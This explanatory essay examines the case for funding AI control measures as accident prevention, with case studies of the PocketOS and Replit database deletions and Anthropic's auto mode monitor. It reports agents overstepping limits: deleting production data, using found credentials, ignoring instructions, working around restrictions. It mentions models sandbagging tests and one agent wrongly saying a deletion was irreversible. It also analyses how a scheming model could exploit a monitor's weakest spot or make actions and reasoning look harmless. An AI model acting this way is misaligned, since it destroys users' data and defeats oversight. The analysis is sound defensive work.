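# Justifying AI control measures by their everyday reliability benefits

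## The case for selling control measures as accident prevention

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits a firm's files, runs commands on its computers and may have credentials for its databases, and it can work for hours unsupervised. Firms use control measures, which are safeguards outside the model that limit the harm it can do, whatever its aims. A common one is a monitor, an automated system that reviews an agent's actions or reasoning and flags or blocks some of them. The monitor is often another AI model. Firms also use approval steps, where a person must agree before the agent proceeds, and restricted access, which includes running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from real systems.

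Much of the harm that agents do is accidental, meaning that the agent causes it without aiming to, through a mistake or by exceeding what the user authorised. In July 2026 several developers complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, and the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, lists whole databases among the losses. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that a handful of the file deletions happened mostly because the model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that records where the user's home folder is, and then mistakenly deleted the home folder itself. In most of these cases the user had given the agent full access and had switched on neither the sandbox nor the automatic review. Other accidents begin with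 an overeager action, which an agent takes to complete its task but which goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

A scheming model, by contrast, pursues aims its developer did not intend and hides this from oversight. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour, used a human analogy in an interview with Wiblin: someone whose goals differ from yours may pretend to share them until they have what they want. In Apollo's experiments, models deliberately failed questions on mathematics tests to avoid losing the ability that the tests measured. Sources disagree about how often this happens outside experiments. Wiblin said in introducing the interview that deployed models regularly deceive users for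 goals of their own, whereas Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice.

Developers who have never caught a model scheming may be hard to persuade that they need protection against it, but those who have just lost a database to an agent already know that agents can do damage. Some advocates of control measures therefore urge developers to monitor and restrict their agents to prevent such accidents, and hope the same measures will also stop a model that deliberately works against its developer.

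### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Accidents with AI agents are frequent and costly.
2. The measures that stop accidents also stop scheming.
3. Developers will pay to prevent accidents.
4. So the measures will already be in place if scheming appears.

*The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026) gives the fullest defence of selling control measures this way. Hobbhahn uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that can automate AI safety research, running projects that would take a human expert six months or longer. An AGI safety product must make such systems safer and turn a profit. The post is written for potential founders, so it focuses more on building and selling the measures than on persuading developers to adopt them. But it depends on the same overlap between what customers will pay for and what is needed to guard against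 scheming.

Apollo Research has acted on this argument. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, and that its new product team would start with monitoring agents. The sales material for the product, Watcher, leads with everyday failures. The launch notice, Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), warned firms that agents delete data and take initiative far beyond their instructions, and listed lying to users alongside sloppy code. Apollo Research's *Watcher* promises to prevent "expensive accidents" and argues that the infrastructure for catching engineering failures can help with security failures too. It also advises firms to treat the agent as a potential adversary. A single monitoring team is behind the product, and its remit, according to Apollo Research's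 *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), ranges from leaked secrets and exceeded instructions to scheming and subverting oversight.

Most of the available figures on the frequency and cost of accidents come from companies that sell protection. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026), a study published by the data-security firm Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev reviewed 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They judged 344 relevant to businesses, and in 188 of those an autonomous system had caused harm with no attacker involved. This count cannot be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many actions agents took over the period or how many firms did not disclose their losses. Surveys give higher figures, but their questions cover attacks and much else besides accidents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), commissioned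 by the agent-security vendor Zenity, nearly half the organisations reported a security incident related to an agent. In another vendor's survey, covered by IT Brief New Zealand, 86% of respondents had investigated at least one AI-related security or operational incident in the past year, and 21% put the cost of their worst security incident at $1 million or more. These figures are probably enough to show that firms know about the problem and that some have paid heavily for it, which is most of what the strategy needs.

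A run of outages at Amazon in March 2026 shows how an accident can prompt new safeguards, but also how hard it is to tell what AI contributed. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports that one outage, on March 2, led to about 120,000 lost orders, and that Amazon then required stricter reviews and extra approvals for critical code changes for three months. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* treats the response as a lesson for other adopters. Amazon disputes much of this. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), it said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that incident an engineer had followed bad advice an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. It also denied introducing new approval requirements. If Amazon is right, the case gives little support to selling control measures as accident prevention, because the agent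 only gave advice and the company did not add the reported approvals.

The idea that the same measures can serve both purposes is an old one. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which gives every program and user only the access the job requires. They said its main purpose was to limit damage from accidents or errors, and it has since become a standard defence against intruders. Writers on AI risk have tended to treat accidents and rogue AI separately. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside placed accidents inside organisations in one category and "rogue AIs", which escape human control, in another, and described the problems in the rogue category as more technical. But some of their remedies for organisational accidents, such as several layers of defence and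 strong information security, would also hinder a rogue AI.

Hobbhahn divides the overlap into two claims. The first is that today's tools will carry over to the AI systems that matter most, because those systems will be similar enough to present ones. Even if a future model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers, becomes unreadable, its interactions with other systems should stay readable for longer because they run through things like code. The second is that solutions to one problem help with others. Access controls that firms install against malicious people also constrain a misaligned model, and a team that has built a well-calibrated monitor for one sort of failure can adapt it to another. Hobbhahn calls this transfer "load-bearing". Anyone who doubts it should reject the whole idea, since without transfer a company would be spending its effort on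 products that teach it nothing about the systems it worries about. Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most obvious candidate for a product that transfers, but concedes that nobody had yet verified this in practice.

Apollo Research says that Watcher monitors trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, every month for engineering teams at growing and multinational companies, but it is not clear that these customers are paying for accident prevention. *Announcing Watcher Live* admits that buyers struggle to weigh the price because the cost of any particular bad action is hard to quantify, and promises better estimates. Customers can see a gain in speed much more easily. When Anthropic made auto mode, its safety check for coding agents, the default on several plans, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) advertised longer unattended work and about 25% more proposed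 code changes alongside the harm prevented. A monitor that sells because it removes interruptions still gets installed, but the customer has a reason to prefer one that interrupts less.

One commenter on *The case for AGI safety products* argued that safety work usually appears as a cost, but that work making AI more reliable and observable has a "negative alignment tax" because it raises AI's commercial value, so firms invest in it unprompted. Another commenter, who was considering building such monitors, feared that they would mainly make AI more useful commercially, something a developer with no interest in safety might do anyway. Without monitors, perhaps firms would deploy fewer agents. Hobbhahn accepted that good monitors may make AI applications more effective, but thought they were unlikely to advance the most capable models and judged the benefits much larger than the risk.

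### What accident savings will buy

An example with invented figures shows how much a monitor could save a firm. The firm's agents take 1,000,000 actions a year, of which 100 are harmful mistakes costing $20,000 each, for a total loss of $2 million. A monitor that catches 83 of the 100 saves $1.66 million. Its miss rate, the share of harmful actions it lets through, is 17%, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode on real overeager actions.

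The monitor costs $200,000 a year to run, and false alarms add about $20,000. In Anthropic's test, the false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that a monitor wrongly flags or blocks, was 0.4%. At that rate the firm would have about 4,000 false alarms a year, each costing $5 in lost time. The running cost is also plausible, since $200,000 is 4% of a $5 million bill for the agents, and Apollo Research puts its monitor's overhead at 3–5% of what the agents cost.

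Now the firm considers another measure, aimed at sabotage (harm a model does on purpose). It costs $500,000 a year and happens to catch three more mistakes.

| Invented yearly figures | Monitor | Further measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including false alarms | $220,000 | $500,000 |
| Extra mistakes caught | 83 | 3 |
| Accident losses avoided | $1,660,000 | $60,000 |
| Net gain from accidents alone | $1,440,000 | –$440,000 |

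Accident savings would justify even a rather poor monitor, since it would break even by catching only 11 mistakes in 100. They would not justify the further measure. Once the monitor is running, the 17 remaining mistakes cost $340,000 a year, so a measure priced at $500,000 would lose money even if it caught all of them.

Sabotage must therefore account for the other $440,000 of expected loss. Let q be the chance in a given year that a model attempts serious sabotage, s the chance that the further measure stops an attempt which would otherwise have succeeded, and L the loss to the firm from a success. The purchase pays if

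q × s × L ≥ $440,000.

If the loss L is $50 million and the measure always works, q has to be at least 0.88%, or about 1.8% if the measure works half the time. A finance department can estimate the number of deleted databases from last year's records, but it has no records for estimating q, and a sceptical department may enter zero. L also excludes harm to people outside the firm, unless the firm bears the cost through legal liability or damage to its reputation. In the worst scenarios for scheming, most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

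Some developers do adopt expensive measures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its expanded monitoring costs roughly 20% of the computing it monitors. This percentage has a different basis from Apollo's, but applied to the invented $5 million bill, it would mean spending $1 million a year, $800,000 more than the cheap monitor, to address remaining mistakes costing $340,000. Savings from preventing routine accidents would not have been enough to prompt this step, which OpenAI took after a serious security incident and early evidence that a coming model might be capable of critical cyberattacks.

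### Average and worst-case detection

The cheap monitor is still in place, and people who use this strategy hope it will do some good against a scheming model. It catches 83% of mistakes, but we can't infer from that figure how much deliberate sabotage it would catch. Simple notation makes the reason clear.

Sort harmful actions into kinds and number the kinds i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let pᵢ be the share of accidents that are of kind i, and dᵢ the chance that the monitor catches an action of that kind. The monitor's detection rate for accidents is then the weighted average

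D = Σ pᵢdᵢ.

Accidents occur in the proportions pᵢ, and nobody selects them for their chance of getting past the monitor. An adversary that knows how well the monitor does on each kind of action can choose the kind with the lowest dᵢ, so the monitor's protection against that adversary is only that lowest value.

Suppose there are 20 equally common kinds of harmful action, and the monitor always catches 19 of them and never catches the twentieth. Each pᵢ is 0.05, so D = 19 × 0.05 = 0.95. The monitor stops 95% of accidents, but it may stop none of the attempts by an adversary who knows which kind it misses.

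The formula also shows that a firm guided only by accidents will spend its improvement money mostly on the common kinds. Raising dᵢ by some amount raises D by pᵢ times that amount, so work on rare kinds barely changes D. (If some kinds cost more than others, the firm will weight them by cost, but the same reasoning applies.) A kind of harm that agents never cause by accident has a pᵢ of zero, so a monitor could stop every accident the firm has ever suffered and still be unable to detect that kind of harm.

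The lowest dᵢ describes the worst case, which a real adversary may not achieve. An adversary that doesn't know which kind of action the monitor misses has to guess, and in the example its first guess fails 19 times in 20. If the firm investigates every block, the adversary may not get another try. The gap may also be useless to it, since an adversary that wants to steal data gains nothing from an unwatched way of deleting test files. If vᵢ is what it gains from a successful action of kind i, it will look for the largest value of (1 – dᵢ)vᵢ, so a firm that guards its most valuable targets well can tolerate some gaps elsewhere. But the formula assumes that a deliberate action is as easy to catch as an accidental one of the same kind, and a model that is trying to hide what it does could push dᵢ below the figure measured on mistakes.

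Computer security distinguished accidents from adversaries long before there were AI agents. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham asked why engineers were still finding bugs in security protocols only two to five messages long, years after publication. They attributed this to a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will, so that the designer is in effect programming a machine that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted Satan's computer with "Murphy's computer", which suffers random faults. Engineers have learned to build software that withstands such faults, but Schneier regards security as a different kind of programming altogether. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* also separates the two, covering unintentional errors before adversaries.

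Trying to tolerate every possible fault, including malicious ones, does not necessarily close the gap. Byzantine fault tolerance, the engineering technique for this, keeps a system working correctly when a limited number of its parts behave arbitrarily. In *Schneider on Security*, Fred Schneider rejects as an oversimplification the inference that this is enough to protect against attack. The usual difficulty is that the guarantee holds only while few parts fail at once. Natural faults tend to affect copies of a program separately, but an attacker who finds a flaw in one copy can exploit it in all of them.

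Average and worst-case detection call for different tests, and Apollo Research offers customers both. A backtest estimates D by replaying past failures to see whether a rule would have caught them. In an adversarial test, people or models look for a low dᵢ by deliberately searching for harmful actions that a safeguard fails to stop. Vendors' headline figures may not clearly measure either. Apollo Research reports that its monitor catches 92.9% of high-severity failures, including all of those in the two most severe grades. Its staff built the test set by inserting chosen types of failure into recordings of real coding sessions, so the figure is an average over a mix that the testers picked. That mix is neither the mix of accidents a given customer will meet nor what an informed adversary would choose.

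### Two objections and a reply

One objection to the strategy is that it assumes the same measures stop both accidents and deliberate harm, when a check tuned to ordinary mistakes may miss deliberate harm. Commercial pressure can make this mismatch worse over time, because customers report the accidents they suffer and the vendor improves the monitor on those. Hobbhahn describes a related danger, "getting pulled sideways", in which a company sets out to build safety tools for AI developers, finds that market too small, and drifts toward business customers whose needs have no clear connection to the original problem.

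The other objection is that a developer may present a monitor's record of catching mistakes as proof that it protects against scheming. That would be safety-washing, which means claiming progress on a safety problem without evidence of it. A developer can do this without being cynical. Hobbhahn admits to a personal worry about motivated reasoning, such as the thought that building monitors for non-safety failures teaches a company to build better monitors in general. This may well be true, but Hobbhahn's point is that the people who profit from believing it are badly placed to judge.

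A count of prevented deletions supplies very little of the evidence needed for a proper argument about scheming. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) separates sabotage from failings such as hallucination, where a model states falsehoods without intending to deceive, because sabotage poses distinct risks as models grow more capable. Anthropic's policy for more capable future models calls for a case that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. Such a case would draw on evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment, with monitoring as one safeguard among several.

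Either objection can apply without the other. A monitor might be quite effective against scheming even though its owner cites the wrong evidence for it, and a scrupulously honest developer might use a monitor that a scheming model could easily get past.

Supporters of the strategy have a good reply to the first objection, because a measure that blocks an action works whatever the motive behind it. Anthropic makes this point about auto mode. It lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection (instructions an attacker has planted in material the agent reads) and a misaligned model with its own goal. The company tuned its check to overeagerness and honest mistakes, but holds that "in all four cases, the defense is to block the action."

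The reply is most convincing for restricted access. An agent with no credentials for the production database cannot use them to delete it, whether by mistake or on purpose. In the notation above, taking the credentials away removes that route from the adversary's list of options, and nobody has to judge whether an action is harmful when the agent attempts it. A monitor depends on that judgement because it blocks only what it recognises as harmful, and the reply does not address deliberate harm that resembles ordinary work.

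Motive also affects what happens after an action is blocked. An agent that has made an honest mistake will usually accept a safer route, and the problem ends there. A scheming model may try something else in pursuit of the same aim, so the delay helps little unless somebody investigates why it tried the first action. Apollo Research has built this concern into Watcher, which scores an action partly by the damage it would do and partly by what it reveals about whether the agent is still acting on the user's intent. Apollo says most failures today show up as damage, but it expects departures from the user's intent to become the most common kind as agents run longer and with more autonomy.

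## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live database its customers were using. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day, when the data still seemed to be lost.

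### What the agent did and what was lost

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into login details that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send Railway commands on the account holder's behalf. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and had not known that it could also delete storage. The agent deleted the volume with a single command, which took nine seconds by Crane's count. The volume held the production database, and PocketOS's backups were deleted with it.

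The deletion was both an overeager action and an honest mistake. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging and had not checked. Many news reports called this a confession. But a model asked to explain an action afterwards can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match the real cause, so the agent's answer is weak evidence of why it deleted the database. Still, nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent was hiding anything or meant to do harm.

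Early reports put the loss at three months of data, because the newest backup PocketOS could still reach was that old. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover any of the data.

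Railway recovered the data about two days after the deletion. According to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed this and said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch. It is unclear why it took two days, since Crane had publicly alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and Cooper had replied that the deletion shouldn't have been possible. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer had all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full". The lasting damage was therefore a weekend of disrupted business and a lot of emergency work.

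A similar accident had happened nine months earlier at Replit, which sells a coding agent and hosting for what the agent builds. Landes was among those who compared the two, in *‘I Violated Every Principle’*. In July 2025 Replit's agent wiped a production database with records on more than 1,200 executives after Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, had told it to make no more changes. The agent told Lemkin that the deletion could not be undone, but Replit's rollback feature worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from production ones. In both cases the agent acted against written instructions, and the company responded by changing its infrastructure.

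### Which safeguards failed

PocketOS had given its agent written rules, including one against ever guessing, and Cursor adds rules of its own. The agent quoted a rule against running destructive or irreversible git commands (git tracks versions of code) unless the user explicitly asks for them. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover storage volumes, and nobody can write a rule for every command an agent might find. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

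PocketOS was already using one of the best models available, though a better one might follow instructions more reliably. Its model, Opus 4.6, had been Anthropic's flagship until the middle of that month, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. In July, Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") reported that the newer Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a database after mistaking production for a test environment. This time the backups saved only part of the data.

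Limited permissions would have stopped the agent regardless of what it believed about the volume, but Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered them. Crane says every Railway token has full permissions, whereas Abdelwahab says customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind, covering the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process made such tokens the easiest to create. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion, but one restricted to production, presumably where the web domains were, might not have, because most of the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not what it can do there.

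Some social media users blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. In a reply quoted by Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, Crane said that PocketOS hadn't given the agent access and that "it found it". His description is fair, but it also shows that an agent's real permissions include every credential it can find on the machine. In interviews for ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security called the incident an access control failure, and Aaron Rose of Check Point recommended giving each agent its own account with the least access it needs. Both are executives at companies that sell security products, but Rose's advice is the old principle of least privilege.

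The command deleted the volume without any confirmation step. Anyone deleting a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, but commands sent by programs took effect at once. PocketOS's setup of Cursor also didn't require a person to approve destructive commands, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the request by text message or email. An agent could type the name, so that suggestion fails Crane's own test. Approval through a message to somebody's phone would meet it if the person understood what they were approving. The agent's command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a hurried engineer might well have approved it.

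The backups failed because the same command could reach them. Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists as a known limitation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Abdelwahab says the command only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but for PocketOS the effect was the same as deletion until Railway stepped in.

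### What would also stop a hostile agent

Within days, Railway changed its API, the interface through which programs send it commands. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on May 1 that a volume deleted through the API now stays recoverable for 48 hours, as in the dashboard. This is a soft delete, in which the system treats the volume as deleted immediately but erases the data only after the 48 hours. Railway now delays deleting backups too. It said it made the change after seeing an AI agent delete a production database with a token found on a developer's machine.

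Some of the safeguards work only if the agent is trying to do what its user wants, and others work either way.

| Safeguard | Needs the agent's good faith? | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Yes | Anything the agent misreads or ignores |
| Confirmation the agent can give itself | Yes | Anything the agent is willing to confirm |
| Approval by a person | Partly, if the person relies on the agent's description | Requests the person misunderstands |
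| Limited permissions | No | Whatever the agent's own task requires it to reach |
| 48-hour undo | No | Damage nobody notices in time; stolen data |
| Separate backups | No | Changes since the last copy; stolen data |

The PocketOS incident is the best evidence for presenting control measures as accident prevention. It led Railway to install, in about a week, a 48-hour delay that would apply to the same command whether a hostile or a careless agent sent it, and nobody had to persuade the company that models might scheme. The Mondaq commentary adds that a technical employee or contractor could have done the same damage, and that the remedies are decades older than AI agents.

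However, the evidence covers only some kinds of harm. A missing production database is easy to notice, and PocketOS complained publicly within minutes, so 48 hours was ample. A model trying to hide its actions would have reason to avoid anything so visible. The ability to undo deletions also doesn't protect against theft. The token gave access to the whole account, and if an agent had used it to copy customer records outside it, Railway could not have undone the copying.

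Railway shipped the undo period immediately, but on tokens Abdelwahab promised only to review the design so that customers could see more easily what access each kind gives. After the incident, Cooper promoted a product called Guardrails as topical, but the two policies it offered at the time restricted public web addresses and network connections, not deletion. Narrower tokens would do more than an undo period against a hostile agent, because they would also limit what it could read or alter. But once customers can reverse an accidental deletion, narrower tokens save them much less money. The same happened in the cost example, where a cheap monitor left too few accident losses to justify a further measure.

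Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's own server for AI tools. Its credentials expire quickly and are never stored in a file, and the customer chooses which projects an agent may touch. These restrictions would apply to a hostile agent too. But nothing in the incident supports Abdelwahab's further claim that, because the server offers only predefined tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". An agent can misuse a permitted tool, and a token left in a file would still work for any agent that found it.

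### Who bore the loss and who paid for the fix

Most of the loss fell on PocketOS and the rental businesses that relied on it. Those businesses hadn't chosen the agent or the host, and Crane wrote that they had no idea any of this was possible. Railway paid for the recovery and for changing its API. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. The AI Incident Database, a public register whose listings don't oblige anyone to pay, lists Anthropic as a developer of the system involved, Crane as a deployer and Cursor as both.

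The companies' standard contracts leave most of the risk with the customer. Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, users who let the agent run code without review assume all the risks, including data loss. The terms limit Anysphere's total liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer paid in the previous six months. A company that negotiated a separate agreement is bound by that instead. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for their own backups, though PocketOS may have been on different terms. Anthropic makes direct users of its services responsible for all the actions its models take on their behalf, and PocketOS was further removed because it used Claude through Cursor.

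These limits weaken the reason to buy safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs a company C a year and would prevent accident losses of A. If the company bears only a share b of those losses, and gains R from a better reputation and from customers who want a safer product, the purchase pays when

b × A + R ≥ C.

A hypothetical customer who has paid Cursor $1,200 over six months and loses $100,000 to a deletion can recover at most $1,200 under the liability cap, so b is at most 1.2%. A safeguard that costs $1 million and prevents $10 million of such losses would be worthwhile for everyone taken together, but it would save the company at most $120,000. To break even, the company would need at least another $880,000 from the safeguard's effects on reputation and demand. The firm in the cost example didn't face this shortfall because the losses were its own.

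The value of R seems to depend heavily on publicity. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, the Railway customer antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* deleting the wrong production volume with the same API command. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to the dashboard. Railway therefore knew about the gap, but did not close it at once after a loss that received little publicity. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and Railway changed the API within days. Cooper said that the improvements were already in development, so the publicity may only have sped them up.

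Customers were asking for more protection too. In sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one participant had already set up an extra backup after reading Crane's post, and another wanted tokens with a limited scope. Railway has a commercial reason to respond to these requests, since a growing number of its users arrive through agents and have less engineering experience than the platform was designed for.

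Reputational pressure falls on the company the public blames, which here was mainly Railway, the target of most of Crane's criticism. The tool maker and the model developer felt less pressure. Cursor users have since reported other deletions on the company's forum. In reply to *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command* (2026), about a server wiped in May, Cursor's staff apologised, said engineers were working on better guardrails, and referred the request for compensation to an email address. In *Critical Windows Data-Loss Incident*, K.J.H_K (2026) wrote that Anysphere had answered a complaint about a wiped drive in August partly by citing its limits on liability. K.J.H_K was still using Cursor, under close supervision, to help rebuild what was lost. Crane, too, told Leib that it would be "stupid" not to keep using AI every day. If customers stay after an accident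 like this, the developer loses little revenue by leaving the safeguard to somebody else.

In the Replit case, one company had built the agent and hosted the database, so it handled the complaint, the apology and the repair. The PocketOS deletion involved several companies, and the one that responded was the host, which could add an undo period without changing the agent. A model developer will probably find the argument that control measures prevent accidents most persuasive when its own staff use the agents, because the deleted files would then be its own.

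## Claude Code's auto mode, a safety check tuned to honest mistakes

Anthropic keeps an internal log of what goes wrong when its staff use Claude Code, its coding agent. Besides the uploaded access token, it includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a codebase) from a shared repository, and another that attempted a migration (a change to how a database is organised) on a production database. In March 2026 Anthropic cited these cases when it explained the design of auto mode, a monitor that decides whether Claude Code's actions may go ahead.

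### What Anthropic offered

Claude Code originally asked its user for approval before it changed a file or ran a command. Anyone who wanted to leave it working on a long task could switch the prompts off, but then nothing would stop a bad command. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented the new mode as a middle option that allowed longer tasks with fewer interruptions, at less risk than running with no checks. Anthropic still advised customers to use the mode in isolated environments.

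The prompts had not been working well. Users approved 93% of them according to Anthropic's March article, and 97% according to its August one. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving one request after another. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Users do reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests, but they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and for those users the realistic alternative to auto mode was no review.

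Customers mainly wanted speed. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who hated approval prompts but whose employer considered it too dangerous to skip them. One engineer, Kai Zhou, had started building a substitute in which a small model approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person, but dropped the project when auto mode came out. One night Zhou left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests (proposed code changes) in the morning.

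Nuro's reason for using a monitor differs slightly from the one the strategy assumes. Nuro wanted to let agents work alone, and the monitor made that acceptable to the people responsible for security. Most subscribers also don't pay separately for the monitor, since Anthropic stopped charging users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra computing on August 7. Anthropic has its own reasons to cover that cost, because the monitor makes its agents more useful and protects its own systems. In one internal case, auto mode stopped an agent whose commands would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.

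### How the check works

Auto mode applies up to three tiers of rules to each action. The first allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and any actions the user has narrowly approved in advance. Auto mode suspends broad advance approvals, such as permission to run any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), because they would let the most damaging commands run unchecked. The second tier allows edits to files inside the project folder. Everything else goes to the third tier, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and handing work to another agent. There, a language model that Anthropic calls the classifier (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch) decides whether the action may run.

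The classifier has two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Most actions clear the first stage, so the slower, more expensive second stage runs only occasionally.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's prose, because an agent that has decided to delete something can usually justify it persuasively. It also removes tool results, such as the text of a web page, because outside attackers can plant instructions there. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent if they look like a hijacking attempt. When Anthropic also let the classifier read the prose and the results, it did worse on overeager actions. When the classifier read only the commands, it missed the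 fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

A drawback of removing the results is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on things the agent has no reason to trust, or bypass review. It must also decide whether the user authorised the action, and by default it treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. In one of the March examples, an agent meets a login error and looks for other tokens, which Anthropic said auto mode would block. A month later the agent at PocketOS did almost exactly the same thing, in a different product without this check.

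When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running unattended, it shuts the agent down instead.

A false alarm does little harm because the agent gets a second chance and usually finds another way to do the job. Attempted sabotage would call for an investigation, which auto mode does not start. But it keeps a list of recent denials, and Anthropic's configuration guide explains how a company can collect them automatically, so a customer who wanted to investigate would have records to work from.

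### Whether motive matters

Anthropic lists four threats, including prompt injection and a misaligned model, but it tuned the classifier to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had seen real examples of these in internal testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. This behavior looks more like overeagerness than a private goal.

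As Anthropic points out, a block works whatever the agent's motive, but the motive can affect which actions the classifier blocks. The classifier blocks an action only if the action reaches it, looks dangerous from the commands and the user's messages, and goes beyond what the user seems to have authorised. An agent that has made a mistake isn't trying to influence these conditions, but a misaligned model that understood the check might be.

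Anthropic partly concedes the point when it describes auto mode as a complement to monitoring the chain of thought. Auto mode can still catch a model that conceals its reasoning if the model's actions break a rule. If the actions look harmless, Anthropic relies on the chain-of-thought monitor to detect the problem in the model's reasoning. A model that made both its actions and its reasoning look harmless would get past both monitors.

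Still, some of the rules have little to do with ordinary carelessness. The March list already covered an agent that disables logging or edits its own permissions. By September, Anthropic's documentation had added writing to the records of the agent's own session and launching another agent without human approval or a sandbox. An overeager agent might do any of these to finish a task, but a model trying to escape oversight would have more reason to. These rules guard against both, which is the overlap the strategy depends on, and Anthropic built them into a product that customers use to save time.

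### Friction against missed harm

Anthropic's March tests used three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, used to measure false positives. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | False positives on real actions | Misses on overeager actions | Misses on artificial data leaks |
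|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

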